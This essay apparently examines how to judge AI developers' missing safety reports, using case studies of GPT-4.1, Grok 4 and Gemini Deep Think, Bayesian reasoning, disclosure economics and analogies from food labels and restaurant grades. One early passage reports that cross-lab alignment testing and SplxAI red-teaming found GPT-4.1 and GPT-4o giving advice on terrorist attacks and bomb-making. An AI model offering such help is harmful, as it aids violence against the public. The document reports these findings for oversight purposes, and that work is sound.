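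CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that when a reporter asked for clarification, a spokesperson cited OpenAI's framework, which focuses on models that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models (existing models given further training) need such tests. But he complained that OpenAI had backed away, without clearly saying so, from an earlier commitment to test them.

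Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's reason. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as later saying that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence. If GPT-4.1 also did not surpass o3 in those three areas, it was presumably below the threshold too, and its release would have complied with this part of the framework.

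A less capable model can still be more willing to help with harm, and the explanation is weaker in that case. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. When instructions encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were more permissive than the researchers expected. Both gave advice on planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, often after only a direct request.

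A competitor ran those tests in simulations, with some of OpenAI's external safety filters switched off. The researchers also saw many of the same behaviours in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it resisted more, and they considered none of the models egregiously misaligned. SplxAI, a company that sells AI security testing, reported in April 2025 that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI had first reused instructions written for GPT-4o, and got better results after spending four to five hours writing new ones.

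In May 2025, OpenAI opened the *Evaluations hub*, a website with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 has no system card, and the hub replaces only part of one. OpenAI describes the hub's results as a snapshot to consider alongside its system cards. It is unknown whether OpenAI ran the full set of framework tests on GPT-4.1, or what the results were if it did.

### Grok 4, July 2025

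xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Eight days later there was still no system card, although the company claimed to have carried out internal evaluations, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a last-updated date of 20 August, six weeks after the release. TIME nevertheless reported at the end of August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either its reporter missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. Archived copies of xAI's website could settle the matter.

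xAI seems not to have explained the delay. One possibility is that it had no finished standard to report against. Its draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, Gallagher writes, and the fuller version came out in August, six months after xAI's own deadline. In the model card, xAI presents its work on Grok 4 as following that framework. The dates are compatible with a company that wrote its rules and its report together after the launch, but they are also compatible with one that responded to criticism. The reason remains unknown.

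Later evidence shows that a report on Grok 4 would have mattered. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI says the model has strong biology and chemistry capabilities, and argues that preventing misuse therefore depends on the safeguards around it. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests. Its *Grok 4* page reports that the model scored lower on safety tests and was more likely to produce harmful content than the other models Microsoft evaluated and offers directly.

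xAI did publish reports on later models: the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April. It also let outside evaluators test the refusals of an early version of Grok 4.20.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026

A developer can also publish an old report instead of a new one. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

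Gallagher's organisation asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Both answers can be true, but the second suggests that Google did not consider the old evaluations sufficient. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

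Google had handled an earlier version differently. In its May 2025 blog post *Gemini 2.5*, it said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think because the mode was "defining the frontier".

A developer can reuse a report and be open about doing so. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that it had not repeated its safety evaluations for the "pro" version, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer, because it considered the existing results strong proxies. Readers may disagree with that judgement, but they know which version OpenAI tested and why it did not test the other.

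Google's first answer would be just as reasonable if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, but outsiders cannot confirm that it did. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers, including Google, and found that none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Google reused a valid report or released a new model before its report was ready.

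In all four cases, the developer eventually published something that readers could compare with its explanation. A developer that fails a test and never reports the result leaves no such record, so the cases outsiders can reconstruct probably make not publishing look more innocent than it is.

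## Deciding how much silence should count against a developer

Readers often cannot find out why a report is missing, but they can still treat the silence as evidence. They can weigh it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The formula requires three figures: the reader's estimate, before looking for a report, of how likely the developer is to fail the standard; how often failing developers stay silent; and how often complying developers do.

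### Bayes' rule in the 20-developer industry

Eight of the 20 developers in the hypothetical industry fail, so a developer has a 40% chance of failing if the reader knows nothing else about it. Seven of the eight that fail are silent, as are three of the 12 that comply. Seven of the 10 silent developers therefore fail, so learning that a developer is silent raises the chance to 70%.

The same calculation works in odds:

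odds of failing, given silence = odds before × (share of failing developers that are silent ÷ share of complying developers that are silent)

The odds start at 8 to 12. Silence multiplies them by 7/8 ÷ 3/12, or 3.5, which makes them 7 to 3.

Now suppose that the complying developers publish more or less often, while the failing ones behave as before.

| Complying developers that publish | Silent and complying | Silent and failing | Chance that a silent developer fails |
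|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 1 | 7 | 88% |
| 9 of 12 | 3 | 7 | 70% |
| 6 of 12 | 6 | 7 | 54% |
| 3 of 12 | 9 | 7 | 44% |

If only three of the 12 complying developers publish, a silent developer is barely more likely to fail than one picked at random. Whether failing developers publish matters less, because nearly all of them are silent already. If the one that published in the original example had also stayed silent, the chance that a silent developer fails would have risen only from 70% to 73%. The figure to look for is therefore how often complying developers publish. If a quarter of them stay silent, silence can at most quadruple the odds of failure, even if every failing developer stays silent.

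The share of developers that are silent also limits how much silence can count against any one of them. The chance that a silent developer fails is highest if every failing developer is silent. It then equals the chance that any developer fails, as estimated before knowing who reported, divided by the share that are silent. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers for the 2025 transparency index, and 16 (70%) submitted no report. A reader who believed that 40% of those 23 failed some standard could put the chance that a silent one failed no higher than 57%.

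Nobody can directly observe how often complying developers publish, because nobody knows which silent developers comply. Economic theory helps somewhat, because it describes when a firm with good results gains from publishing them.

### Why every developer might publish

Under certain conditions, every firm gains from publishing except the worst, for which publishing makes no difference. Economists call this result unraveling. Grossman derived it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

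Suppose that each developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally common. Each knows its own score and wants readers to think it is as high as possible. If nobody published, readers would assume the average, 0.5, for everyone, so every developer above 0.5 would gain from publishing. Readers who understand this will conclude that the silent developers lie between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Now everyone above 0.25 gains from publishing, which lowers the average of the silent group to 0.125, and so on until readers assume that any silent developer scores zero. Developers and readers who think the argument through will reach this conclusion without the steps having to happen one after another.

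In Grossman's example, a single seller, with no competitors to force disclosure, offers boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers can assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples in the box could have labelled it "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can assume that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. Likewise, if a developer reports only that its model scored below a danger threshold, a sceptical reader will assume that it scored just below.

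In Milgrom's model, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that any withheld fact is unfavourable, a response Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

The argument depends on reports being truthful and checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify after the sale, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. Outsiders can likewise check a score on a public test if the settings are documented, but a statement that a company takes safety seriously is like the promise, because a careless company can make it too.

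The theory also requires that publishing cost nothing and that readers know the developer has results. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few readers of a system card could do. Readers must be as sceptical as the theory assumes, a condition the next section examines.

Finally, the developer must gain from readers knowing that it is good. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases where the informed party never profits from revealing everything. For instance, a buyer who proves the most she would pay for something will be charged that price. A developer might be in a similar position if regulators responded to each good result by demanding as much from its next model. In the cases the paper studies, full disclosure, partial disclosure and complete silence are all possible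 outcomes, so silence has no fixed meaning.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists further reasons why firms with good results hold back. One is that disclosing now makes it harder to explain silence later if results get worse. This seems a realistic worry for a company that releases a new model every few months and has never published a safety report.

### When publishing is costly

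Economists have worked out what happens when publishing has a cost. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) credits the basic result to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, who published it in the early 1980s. The cost, *c*, can include staff time, revealed trade secrets and legal exposure. It is measured on the 0-to-1 scale, so if *c* is 0.1, the developer would accept readers scoring it 0.1 lower to avoid publishing.

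A developer with score *x* ends up with *x* − *c* if it publishes. If it stays silent, it gets whatever score readers assume for silent developers, which is the same for all of them. Developers above some cut-off *t* will therefore publish, and those below will not. The silent developers then have scores between 0 and *t*, so readers assume *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

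*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

Developers that score below 2*c* stay silent, and readers assume they score *c*. With a publishing cost *c* of 0.1, the bottom fifth of developers are silent. A developer that scores 0.18 stays silent even though readers will assume it scored 0.1, because publishing would leave it with only 0.08. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes and silence carries no information.

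Suppose the pass mark for compliance is 0.4, so that 40% of developers fail, as in the industry of 20. If the publication cost is 0.2 or less, every silent developer fails. If it is 0.3, every developer below 0.6 is silent, and two thirds of them fail. A small cost is therefore a poor excuse for silence, because a developer that had passed would have published anyway. When a company says its team was too busy to publish, a reader can compare the work the report would have taken with what a good result would have been worth to the company.

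### When the developer may have no results

Another model assumes that publishing is free but that readers don't know whether a developer has anything to publish. Kartik and colleagues trace this model to Dye, with later work by Jung and Kwon. Each developer has results with probability *p*, and a developer without results cannot prove that it has none, so readers cannot tell whether a silent developer has no results or is hiding them.

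Call the score that readers assume for a silent developer *v*. A developer with results publishes them if its score is above *v*. The silent group then contains a share 1 − *p* of all developers that have no results, with an average score of 1/2, and a share *pv* that have results below *v*, with an average of *v*/2. The score that readers assume should equal the average of the whole group:

*v* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pv* × *v*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pv*]

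Multiplying this out gives *pv*² + 2(1 − *p*)*v* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*v* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*))

If half of the developers have results, silence is worth 0.41, not far below the overall average of 0.5. If 90% do, it is worth 0.24, because developers with bad results have fewer developers without results to hide among. But even a few developers without results are enough to stop the unraveling early. If 99% of developers have results, silence is still worth 0.09.

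In this model, the total share of silent developers, *s* = (1 − *p*) + *pv*, equals √(1 − *p*). A reader who has counted the silent share can therefore calculate a silent developer's expected score, *s*/(1 + *s*), without knowing *p*. In the model with a publication cost, the expected score is *s*/2. The table applies both formulas, again with a pass mark of 0.4.

| Share silent | Assumed score if publishing is costly | Assumed score if results may not exist | Chance of failing if publishing is costly | Chance of failing if results may not exist |
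|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 80% | 70% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 57% | 57% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 44% | 44% |

The two explanations lead to similar answers, especially when most developers are silent, so a reader who doesn't know which one applies can still get a rough estimate from the share of silent developers. One model assumes that all developers face the same cost, and the other assumes that they are all equally likely to have results. No real group fits either assumption, so the estimate is only a starting point for judging a particular company.

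### Choosing not to test

A developer may have no results because it chose not to run a test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will avoid testing only if disclosure is mandatory.

If publishing is voluntary and testing is free, a test cannot hurt the seller. It can publish a good result, or hide a bad one and look as if it never tested. But buyers can work out that every seller has reason to test, so they assume that silent sellers are hiding results, and unraveling follows. If sellers must publish every result, a test can hurt a seller as well as help it. A seller that declines to test can then truthfully say that it has nothing to publish, and buyers have no reason to think it worse than average.

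On the 0-to-1 scale, a developer that tests under voluntary publication gains *x* − *v* if its score is above *v*, and otherwise loses only the cost of the test. Averaged over all possible scores, the gain is (1 − *v*)²/2, or about 0.17 when silence is worth 0.41. If the developer has to publish whatever it finds, its expected score after testing is 0.5, which is also what readers assume about a developer that has not tested. The expected gain is then zero, so even a cheap test isn't worth running.

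Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, add a cost of testing that differs between firms and that consumers cannot see. Even under voluntary disclosure, some firms don't test because it costs too much, and consumers can't tell them from firms that are hiding bad results. Unlike developers on the simple scale, firms in this model also set prices, so they gain something from testing even if they must publish the results. But they gain less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer of them test.

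Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure lets firms hide bad results, but it also leads them to run more tests and so publish more good results. The two rules are equivalent if firms must pay for any harm, however careful they were, because consumers who are always compensated don't need to worry about risk. This exception is of little use for AI risks so large that no developer could pay for the damage.

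A developer that has not tested may also be riskier than average. Polinsky and Shavell mainly assume that firms know nothing about their product's risk before they test it. They note that if firms do have some idea, consumers should infer above-average harm from a decision not to test, since firms that expect bad news have the most reason to avoid the test. This inference is strongest when testing is cheap for the company, so Meta's confirmation that it did not test specifically for self-replication is stronger evidence of above-average risk than the same statement from a startup would be.

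Rules that require testing usually cover only particular tests. American regulations, for example, make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier, as Polinsky and Shavell point out. An AI developer's safety framework can have similar gaps. If the framework promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons and the developer publishes no result, readers can reasonably assume that the developer either has a result or has broken its promise. They can infer much less from its silence about a test the framework never mentioned.

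Developers also choose which tests to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers who don't know the quality of their product but can pay for a test they choose. These sellers settle on a test and a disclosure policy that make silence worth as little as possible, and simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate the market. A missing pass is a bad sign if nearly every developer could pass the test, even though a pass then proves little.

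### When hiding a result is risky

In the models so far, a developer that hides a bad result faces only its readers' suspicion. In practice, it may also have to worry that whistleblowers, auditors or an accident will expose the result. As an example of the possible penalty, Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

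A penalty for hiding results makes silence a weaker sign of poor results, because more developers with poor results publish them, and those that stay silent are more likely to have no results. Suppose that 90% of developers have results and that hiding them carries an expected penalty of 0.3. A developer then hides its result only if the score that readers assume for silent developers exceeds its true score by more than 0.3. In the model, only developers that score below about 0.05 now hide their results, and readers should assume a score of 0.35 for a silent developer, compared with 0.24 without the penalty.

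*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds a related effect in financial markets. When firms risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, investors can take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so healthy firms have less need to announce good news and disclose less of it. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer only if it expects to be caught withholding bad results, which is doubtful for a test that a handful of employees ran on an unreleased model.

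### When outsiders test the same model

Kartik and colleagues mainly ask what happens when several parties hold evidence about the same unknown fact. This setup is a better match for a developer and an outside laboratory testing the same model than for two rivals each reporting on their own models.

If neither publishing nor hiding a result has a downside for the developer, the outside laboratory doesn't change what the developer publishes. If publishing has a downside, the laboratory leads the developer to publish less. A developer just below the cut-off knows that its model is better than readers will assume from silence, but it expects the outside tests to move readers towards the truth anyway, so it has less reason to publish its own report. If hiding has a downside, the laboratory leads the developer to publish more. In this case, the developers tempted to hide a result have models worse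 than readers will assume from silence, and they expect the outside tests to expose this.

Silence should count less against a developer if publishing would be expensive and competent outsiders are testing the model. But the outside results may not make up for the missing report. Kartik and colleagues give cases where publishing is expensive and adding a second source of evidence leaves a decision-maker worse off, because the first source then discloses less.

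Secret testing causes a different problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who runs one public test and can then run more in private, publishing only the results it likes. If readers know the maximum number of private tests, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by publishing that many results. If they don't, they may suspect that it has left out bad results, which can make even an honest report less convincing. A developer that lists its planned tests in advance tells readers how many results to expect, although it could still run others.

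### Judging a particular developer's silence

Readers can use the facts below to decide whether to treat a developer's silence as a sign of the worst case or as uninformative.

| Fact to check | Points towards the worst case | Points towards no information |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's record | It published this kind of report for earlier models | It has never published one |
| Comparable developers | Most have published | Most are silent |
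| Whether results exist | It says it ran the test, or promised to run it | It probably lacked the means or the time |
| Cost of testing | Small for a company of its size | Large for a company of its size |
| Cost of publishing | A single score or a yes-or-no answer would be enough | Any useful answer would help attackers or create legal risk |
| Reward for a good result | Customers or regulators favour developers that can show one | Nobody would treat the developer differently |
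| Risk in hiding a bad result | Outsiders would probably never learn of it | Auditors or whistleblowers would probably reveal it |
| Time since release | Months | Days or a few weeks |

These facts help the reader estimate the two silence rates in Bayes' rule. Suppose the reader starts with a 40% chance of failure for each of two developers. One is a large company that says it tested its latest model and has published reports for nine of its last ten models. The reader might judge that it would publish 90% of the time if the model passed and 10% of the time if it failed. Silence then multiplies the odds of failure by nine, which raises the chance to 86%. The other is a startup that has never published a safety report. If it would publish 10% of the time after passing and 5% after failing, its silence raises the chance only to 41%.

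The facts in the table overlap. A company with a long record of publishing will usually also have the staff to test, so counting both facts in full would exaggerate the evidence. It is better to estimate the two rates from all the facts together than to adjust the odds separately for each.

Google's silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April 2025 would have looked bad on most of these points, but the model had been out for only days. Google published passing results later that month, so a reader who had put the chance of failure at 86% in the first week would have given too little weight to how long a report takes to finish. The estimate would have been much better justified if Google had still published nothing six months later.

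## How readers misjudge silence

Unraveling requires readers to assume the worst about silence, and real readers rarely do. In experiments, they usually lower their opinion of someone who stays silent, but too little to remove the incentive to withhold poor results.

### A guessing game with 324 subjects

Jin and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Their 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds. In each round, a computer paired the subjects anonymously and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. All five numbers were equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or stay silent. The other player, the receiver, then guessed it to the nearest half. Receivers earned more the closer they guessed, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed higher.

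Senders could not lie, reporting was free, and receivers knew that every sender had a number. These conditions ruled out most of the harmless reasons an AI developer might have for silence. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. In practice, senders reported 11% of ones, 44.5% of twos, over 80% of threes and over 90% of fours and fives.

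The researchers ran three versions of the game. In one, subjects kept the same role throughout, and in the other two, the computer randomly reassigned roles each round. Only one group received feedback, which showed both players the true number as soon as each round ended.

| Group | Subjects | Average guess after silence | Average of the unreported numbers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 114 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.51 |
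| Random roles, no feedback | 120 | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| Random roles, feedback | 90 | 1.90 | 1.68 | 0.22 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news. If they had ignored it, they would have guessed about 3, the average of all five numbers. Their guesses were lower than that but still too high. Always guessing 1 would have missed the average of the unreported numbers by even more in all three groups, because senders also withheld many twos and some threes. A reader who wants to be accurate should therefore estimate what silent senders are like instead of assuming the worst.

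Because receivers were lenient about silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 had no reason to report. Without feedback, a sender with a 1 could expect a guess of about 2.3 by staying silent, but only 1.3 to 1.5 by reporting. Some receivers guessed too high even when they had been given the number, perhaps out of confusion or sympathy. For senders with a 2, the average guess was about 2.2 or 2.3 either way. Senders seem to have understood this. When the researchers asked those in the fixed-role group what receivers had guessed after silence, their average answer was 2.27, which was almost exactly right.

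### Why receivers guessed too high

Receivers underestimated how often senders with middling numbers reported them. In the two groups without feedback, receivers thought senders had reported about 27% of twos, when the true figure was 42%. They also underestimated the rate for threes. As a result, they overestimated how many of the unreported numbers were twos and threes.

The same mistake would distort a reader's estimate for the hypothetical industry of 20. A reader who thinks that only six of the 12 complying developers publish, when nine do, will estimate a 54% chance that a silent developer fails, instead of 70%.

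Without feedback, subjects who switched between sender and receiver overestimated by about as much as those who never switched. Higher stakes made no statistically significant difference. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers lost 9% of the most they could have expected to earn, compared with 11% before.

The researchers also showed subjects how often senders had reported each number during the session, then had them play five more rounds. In a VoxEU column about the 2015 version of the study, the researchers had recommended this kind of summary as a realistic remedy, but their 2018 revision found that it did not significantly improve subjects' guesses.

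Immediate feedback after every round did make receivers' guesses more accurate. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 after silence, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers in the fixed-role group without feedback were still guessing 2.18 when the true average was 1.59. As guesses fell, senders with a 2 had a reason to report it, and more of them did.

The basic result held in two more sets of sessions without feedback. With 84 subjects and numbers from 1 to 10, receivers overestimated by 0.80. With 212 subjects at New York University and the original five numbers, they overestimated by 0.45.

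These averages hide large differences between people. The researchers estimated how sceptical each receiver was, and most were close to one of two extremes, either drawing the correct inference from silence or ignoring it. In the version published in 2021, Jin and colleagues therefore say that "many" receivers are insufficiently sceptical. Two analysts reading the same AI safety reports might likewise disagree sharply about a missing one, and averaging their views would hide their disagreement.

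### Films that studios hid from critics

Film studios usually show films to critics before release, but they sometimes withhold them. In *To Review or Not to Review* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that withheld films earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than their quality and other features would predict. Their 2013 paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, uses the same data.

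The researchers collected all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas at once between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Critics later gave these films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none scored above 67, so an audience could have taken a missing review as a strong sign of a bad film. The researchers compared takings for the 1,303 films with known budgets, adjusting for ratings by critics and fans, budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars and genre.

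Withholding a film from critics should have made no difference to its takings if audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the missing reviews. *To Review or Not to Review* proposes that some people instead assumed a withheld film was better than it was. In support of this, fans rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, which suggests that audiences were disappointed. The effect on takings was also weaker in foreign markets such as Mexico, where films tend to open after the American reviews have appeared. An earlier draft of the paper, based on 856 films, found no effect on DVD sales.

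The study does not prove that withholding a film from critics raised its takings, because studios chose which films to withhold and never withheld a very good one. The link between withholding and higher takings was statistically significant in 2006–2009, when studios withheld about 18% of the films analysed, but not in 2000–2005, when they withheld about 6%. It was at least as large for total takings as for the opening weekend, even though critics' ratings were available by Monday. If missing reviews were the only cause, the link should have faded once people could read them.

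Brown and colleagues suggest that studios withheld more films from critics over time because they learned that unreviewed films often did well enough, while audiences were slow to become suspicious. AI developers could learn the same lesson if nobody reacts when they leave out a safety report.

The researchers acknowledge that many filmgoers probably did not know a studio had withheld a film from critics. Receivers in the laboratory, by contrast, saw a blank space where the number should have been. Someone who reads only a headline about AI safety grades is more like the filmgoer, and may not know that some developers published nothing.

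### Newer experiments and professional readers

Montero and Sheth report in *Naivety about hidden information* that studies commonly find people too little sceptical when information is withheld. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had senders disclose or withhold information that in some cases reflected on the receivers themselves. Receivers were less sceptical than usual when scepticism would have led to an unflattering conclusion, but no more sceptical than usual when it would have led to a flattering one. An investor who has backed an AI developer, or an official who has approved its product, may similarly prefer a harmless explanation for a missing report, although the experiment did not test people in that position.

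Partial disclosure can also mislead readers. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could reveal several attributes expected that revealing only one would make receivers more suspicious, but it did not. A developer that published its cyberattack results but nothing about biological weapons might therefore face less suspicion than it expected.

Under some conditions, disclosure comes close to what the theory predicts. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) found virtually full disclosure when disclosure costs were low and subjects in effect decided one after another, so they had to reason fewer steps ahead. Jin and colleagues also cite a 1989 experiment in which buyers bid against each other for items of unknown quality, and prices did unravel for items whose quality sellers had not disclosed. Competition between well-informed buyers may therefore offset some of the leniency of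 individual buyers.

The best evidence about professionals comes from finance. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, studied companies that run many investment funds and advertise only some of them. They found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile for performance. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals failed to allow for this selection unless the advertisement made it obvious. In a further experiment, about a large and well-known company, a simple cue about the full set of funds corrected the error, though people's skill in statistical reasoning also mattered.

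Investors also tend to treat an unexplained delay in a company's earnings report as bad news, and even an ordinary explanation such as a power cut can reassure them, according to Rice Business, the research site of Rice University's business school. Listed companies report on a regular timetable, so investors know when a report is late. A fund company has no comparable duty to advertise its weaker funds, and readers of its advertisements may never think about them. Professionals may be no better than students at noticing an absence, but they may react quickly once a deadline makes it visible.

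### From the laboratory to AI safety reports

Feedback was the only remedy that worked in Jin and colleagues' study, and readers of AI safety reports get very little of it. Google took about a month to publish its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a reader who misjudges a developer that never publishes may never learn of the mistake.

The feedback readers do get probably makes them more lenient, because developers with good results are more likely to publish eventually. Even accurate feedback on one type of report may not help readers judge another. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which subjects struggled to apply what they had learned with one range of possible values to a different range.

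Regulators and analysts have advantages that the students in the experiment lacked. They can ask a developer why it has not published, consult colleagues and look up the developer's record, and some regulators can demand the results. The students could not look up a record because the experimenters kept players anonymous so that nobody could build a reputation.

They also face a harder problem, because real developers can have harmless reasons for silence that the game ruled out. We therefore can't use the size of the students' error to predict how far off a regulator's estimate is likely to be. But regulators probably err for the same reason as the students, which is that they underestimate how often those with decent results would have reported them.

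### Guarding against lenient reading

A reader who has listed the developers in advance can add the date each report is expected, so that a missing one shows up as overdue. Anyone citing a figure from the reports should also state how many developers it leaves out. "Nine of the ten developers that published comply, and another ten published nothing" gives readers the kind of cue that helped in the mutual fund experiment, which "90% comply" omits.

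The reader should also enter an estimate of compliance for each missing report. Spreadsheet programs normally leave blank cells out of an average, which amounts to assuming that silent developers comply at the same rate as those that published. In the example industry of 20 developers, leaving the ten silent ones blank gives a compliance rate of 90%. Entering zero for each of them gives 45%. Entering 0.3, the chance that a silent developer complies in this example, gives the correct 60%.

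The number depends mainly on how often complying developers publish, and the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment misjudged this kind of rate. Imagining the developer's decision may not be enough to estimate the rate, since subjects who had played as senders made the same mistake. Past publication rates for similar models are a better starting point.

Someone with no stake in the answer should set the number, preferably before hearing the developer's explanation. The reader can also decide in advance which explanations would change it.

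Finally, readers can get some of the feedback they lack by recording their estimates about silent developers and checking them whenever results come out. Developers that never publish should stay in the record as unresolved cases. Otherwise, the record will consist mostly of developers that eventually published good results.

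## What other voluntary reporting schemes show about those who stay out

Outsiders rarely see the safety results that AI developers don't publish, so they can only estimate how silent developers compare with those that report. Researchers have compared the two groups directly in some other industries, where a law later forced silent firms to report or a regulator already had their results. Silent firms usually had worse results than reporting firms when reports revealed a firm's performance. In schemes that firms could join without revealing their performance, the participants were sometimes the worse performers.

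### Salad dressings and restaurant grades

Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition labels compulsory on most American food, producers could choose whether to print them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examined salad dressing labels and supermarket sales data from before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most higher-fat dressings did not.

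A shopper could therefore tell that an unlabelled dressing was not low in fat, but not how much fat it contained, because unlabelled dressings varied widely. According to unraveling theory, the makers of medium-fat dressings should have labelled them to set them apart from the fattest. Sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once they had labels. Shoppers may have assumed that these dressings contained less fat than they did, much as the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Shoppers may also have thought little about fat until they saw it on a label.

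Since 2007, Maricopa County, Arizona, has posted online the violations found at every routine restaurant inspection. In October 2011, it also began offering restaurants a voluntary letter grade from A to D. An inspector arrives unannounced and, before starting, asks the manager whether the restaurant wants a grade. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade on its website and gives the restaurant a card, which the restaurant does not have to display. If the manager declines, the county lists the restaurant as "not participating" but still posts the violations, next to a chart for converting them into a grade.

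*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) used the chart to work out the missing grades for about 65,000 inspections. Restaurants had accepted a grade 58% of the time. The rate was 66% for those that earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D. Managers decided before they knew the result, but they could often guess it, because a restaurant that earned an A had a 73% chance of earning another at its next inspection.

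Almost half (49%) of the restaurants that declined would have received an A. Together, these figures imply that about 70% of posted grades were As, compared with 61% of all grades, so a diner who looked only at posted grades would have overestimated the share of As by about nine percentage points. About 55% of restaurants that fell short of an A declined, compared with 34% of those that earned one. By Bayes' rule, a missing grade therefore multiplied the odds that a restaurant fell short of an A by only about 1.6.

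Among the A restaurants, those with no violations at their most recent inspection were less likely to have accepted a grade than those with one to three minor violations (60% versus 67%). Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling, in which the best firms stay silent to distinguish themselves from merely good firms that are eager to prove their quality. A job applicant with glowing references might leave out good exam results for the same reason. In support of this explanation, A restaurants with better Yelp reviews and better inspection histories were less likely to disclose, while restaurants with lower grades showed no such pattern. The theory paper *False Modesty* uses the Maricopa grades to examine whether people sometimes treat boasting about good news as bad news.

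Countersignaling works only if customers have another source of information, such as reviews. Even then, it may not serve them well. In the American Economic Association's account of the study, Jin says that the system leaves consumers to infer which restaurants are clean, when inspectors should be making this easier. Some restaurants probably also stayed out for more ordinary reasons. The owner may have been away when the inspector came, or employees may have found it easiest to say no.

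Restaurants that accepted a grade could then choose whether to display the card. A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood and found that 21 had accepted a grade, but only seven displayed it inside. All seven had an A, while six of the 14 that kept the card out of sight had a B or C. The sample is tiny, and the researchers say it does not represent the county.

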